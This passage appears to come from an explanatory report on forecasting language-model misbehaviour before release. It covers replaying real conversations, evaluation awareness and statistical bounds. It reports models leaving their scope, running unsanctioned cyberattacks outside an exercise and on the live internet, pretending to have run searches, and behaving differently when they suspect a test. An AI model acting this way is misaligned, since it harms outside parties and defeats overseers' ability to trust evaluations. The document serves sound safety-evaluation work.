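In the running example, no predictor could have foreseen the change at episode 501 from the log alone. But if the change comes from a software update, the operator can run the updated agent on old tasks before deploying it. In 100 replayed tasks, the updated agent would leave its scope about 25 times, compared with about six for the old version.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this idea at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tools. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast, which they compared with the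 share found by the same check on real traffic after release.

The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of the categories. In those categories, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in 7.

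The size of each rate was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simplest rival forecast was that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The replays were closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average log loss was no better. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially and in only 3 of the other 9.

The largest error was for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error, like most of the large ones, mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that without such differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

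The team registered only the first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the software and registered a second set six weeks later, before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, and both corrections made the comparison less favourable to their own method.

When Williams and colleagues replaced recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replays of these older chats correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. The loss of accuracy is modest for such old data, but people were using a chatbot in both cases. They warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness when a model gains new kinds of access or tools.

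Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and found none. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of such misbehaviour at 0.0004%, but only if a reviewer would recognise even a single case. The researchers assume only that their search notices anything that occurs at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten unknown kinds. Their limit is 0.003%, about seven times higher. They add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance that it would is about 10%).

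The method's clearest advantage is that the model seldom identifies the replays as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this measure and two others, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, giving it the original transcript and a copy of the code. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had neither the transcript nor the code.

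OpenAI used the same approach to compare Astra with Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at the highest level, which puts the upper limit on each model's rate of such behaviour at about 1 in 18,000, if the monitor misses nothing. These rates come from simulations, so they are forecasts that need checking against real use. The simulation was also less convincing this time. In 9.6% of the runs, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

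### The same two models in different tests

In another test, AISI found the opposite ranking. It gave models difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be open by accident, with OpenAI's protective classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed an attack on software outside the exercise in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI also reports more frequent unsanctioned attack activity than with previous OpenAI models.

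| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI |
| False data labels in Apollo's baseline runs | 36% | 0.17% | OpenAI |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Harmful outcomes in workplace tests, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | OpenAI |
| Completed attack outside AISI's exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% | Help Net Security |

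A forecaster who had seen only the four tests in which Astra improved would have expected it to improve in AISI's test too. The results don't contradict one another, because the five tests put the models in different situations and count different things. But they show that a forecaster can't assume a model that behaves better than its predecessor on one kind of task will also do so on another.

The wording of the task can matter as much as the version of the model. The system card reports that AISI saw 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When they more explicitly ruled it out, AISI saw 2 in 500, a rate thirty times lower. Even the lower result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. The 12% is well below the 29.2% in the later report, so the two may rest on different set-ups or ways of counting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*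 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AISI test in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. According to the card, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in that test.

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its attack results. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the 29.2% result is weak evidence about its behaviour in deployment. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. The card mentions earlier incidents in which other developers' models called parts of a real environment simulated and then acted outside their scope.

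Such actions have also happened outside simulations. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% rate is an average over different models, so it is not a forecast for any one of them.

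Apollo's results raise the opposite worry, that good behaviour in a test may reflect awareness of the test. Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41% of Apollo's samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The figure of 0 in 20,000 is calculated correctly, but an operator can't assume that it applies when nothing suggests to the model that it is being watched.

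### Counting versions instead of runs

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one model on one distribution of tasks. An updated model has a new failure rate, and the old runs constrain it only if something limits how much an update can change the rate. If AISI's result of no failures for GPT-5.5 had come from 500 runs, the limit would have been 0.6%. Sol's rate is ten times that, and Astra's is nearly fifty times. More runs with GPT-5.5 would have lowered the limit and increased the error in using it to predict Sol's and Astra's rates.

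Each past update counts as one trial of how far updates move the rate of a behaviour. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for three updates, from GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Each comparison covers 20 categories, but the 60 results are not independent, because one fault in the replay software can spoil many categories at once. Even if all three forecasts had been good, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a bad forecast for the next update would be 63%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 good forecasts in a row. These calculations also assume that the updates are alike, but developers change their training methods between them.

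A good record therefore supports trust in the method for models and tasks like those already tested. It gives much less reason to trust a forecast for a model that nobody has run, or for a kind of task missing from the replays. The operator can avoid relying on forecasts for untested models by testing every new version before use. If the agent behaves the same in tests as in deployment, 29 runs on typical tasks without a violation are enough evidence that the risk of a violation is below the operator's 10% threshold.

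That threshold assumes that a violation loses the operator ten times as much as supervision does. If it loses a thousand times as much, the operator needs about 3,000 clean runs, and if it loses a million times as much, about three million. The count restarts with every update.
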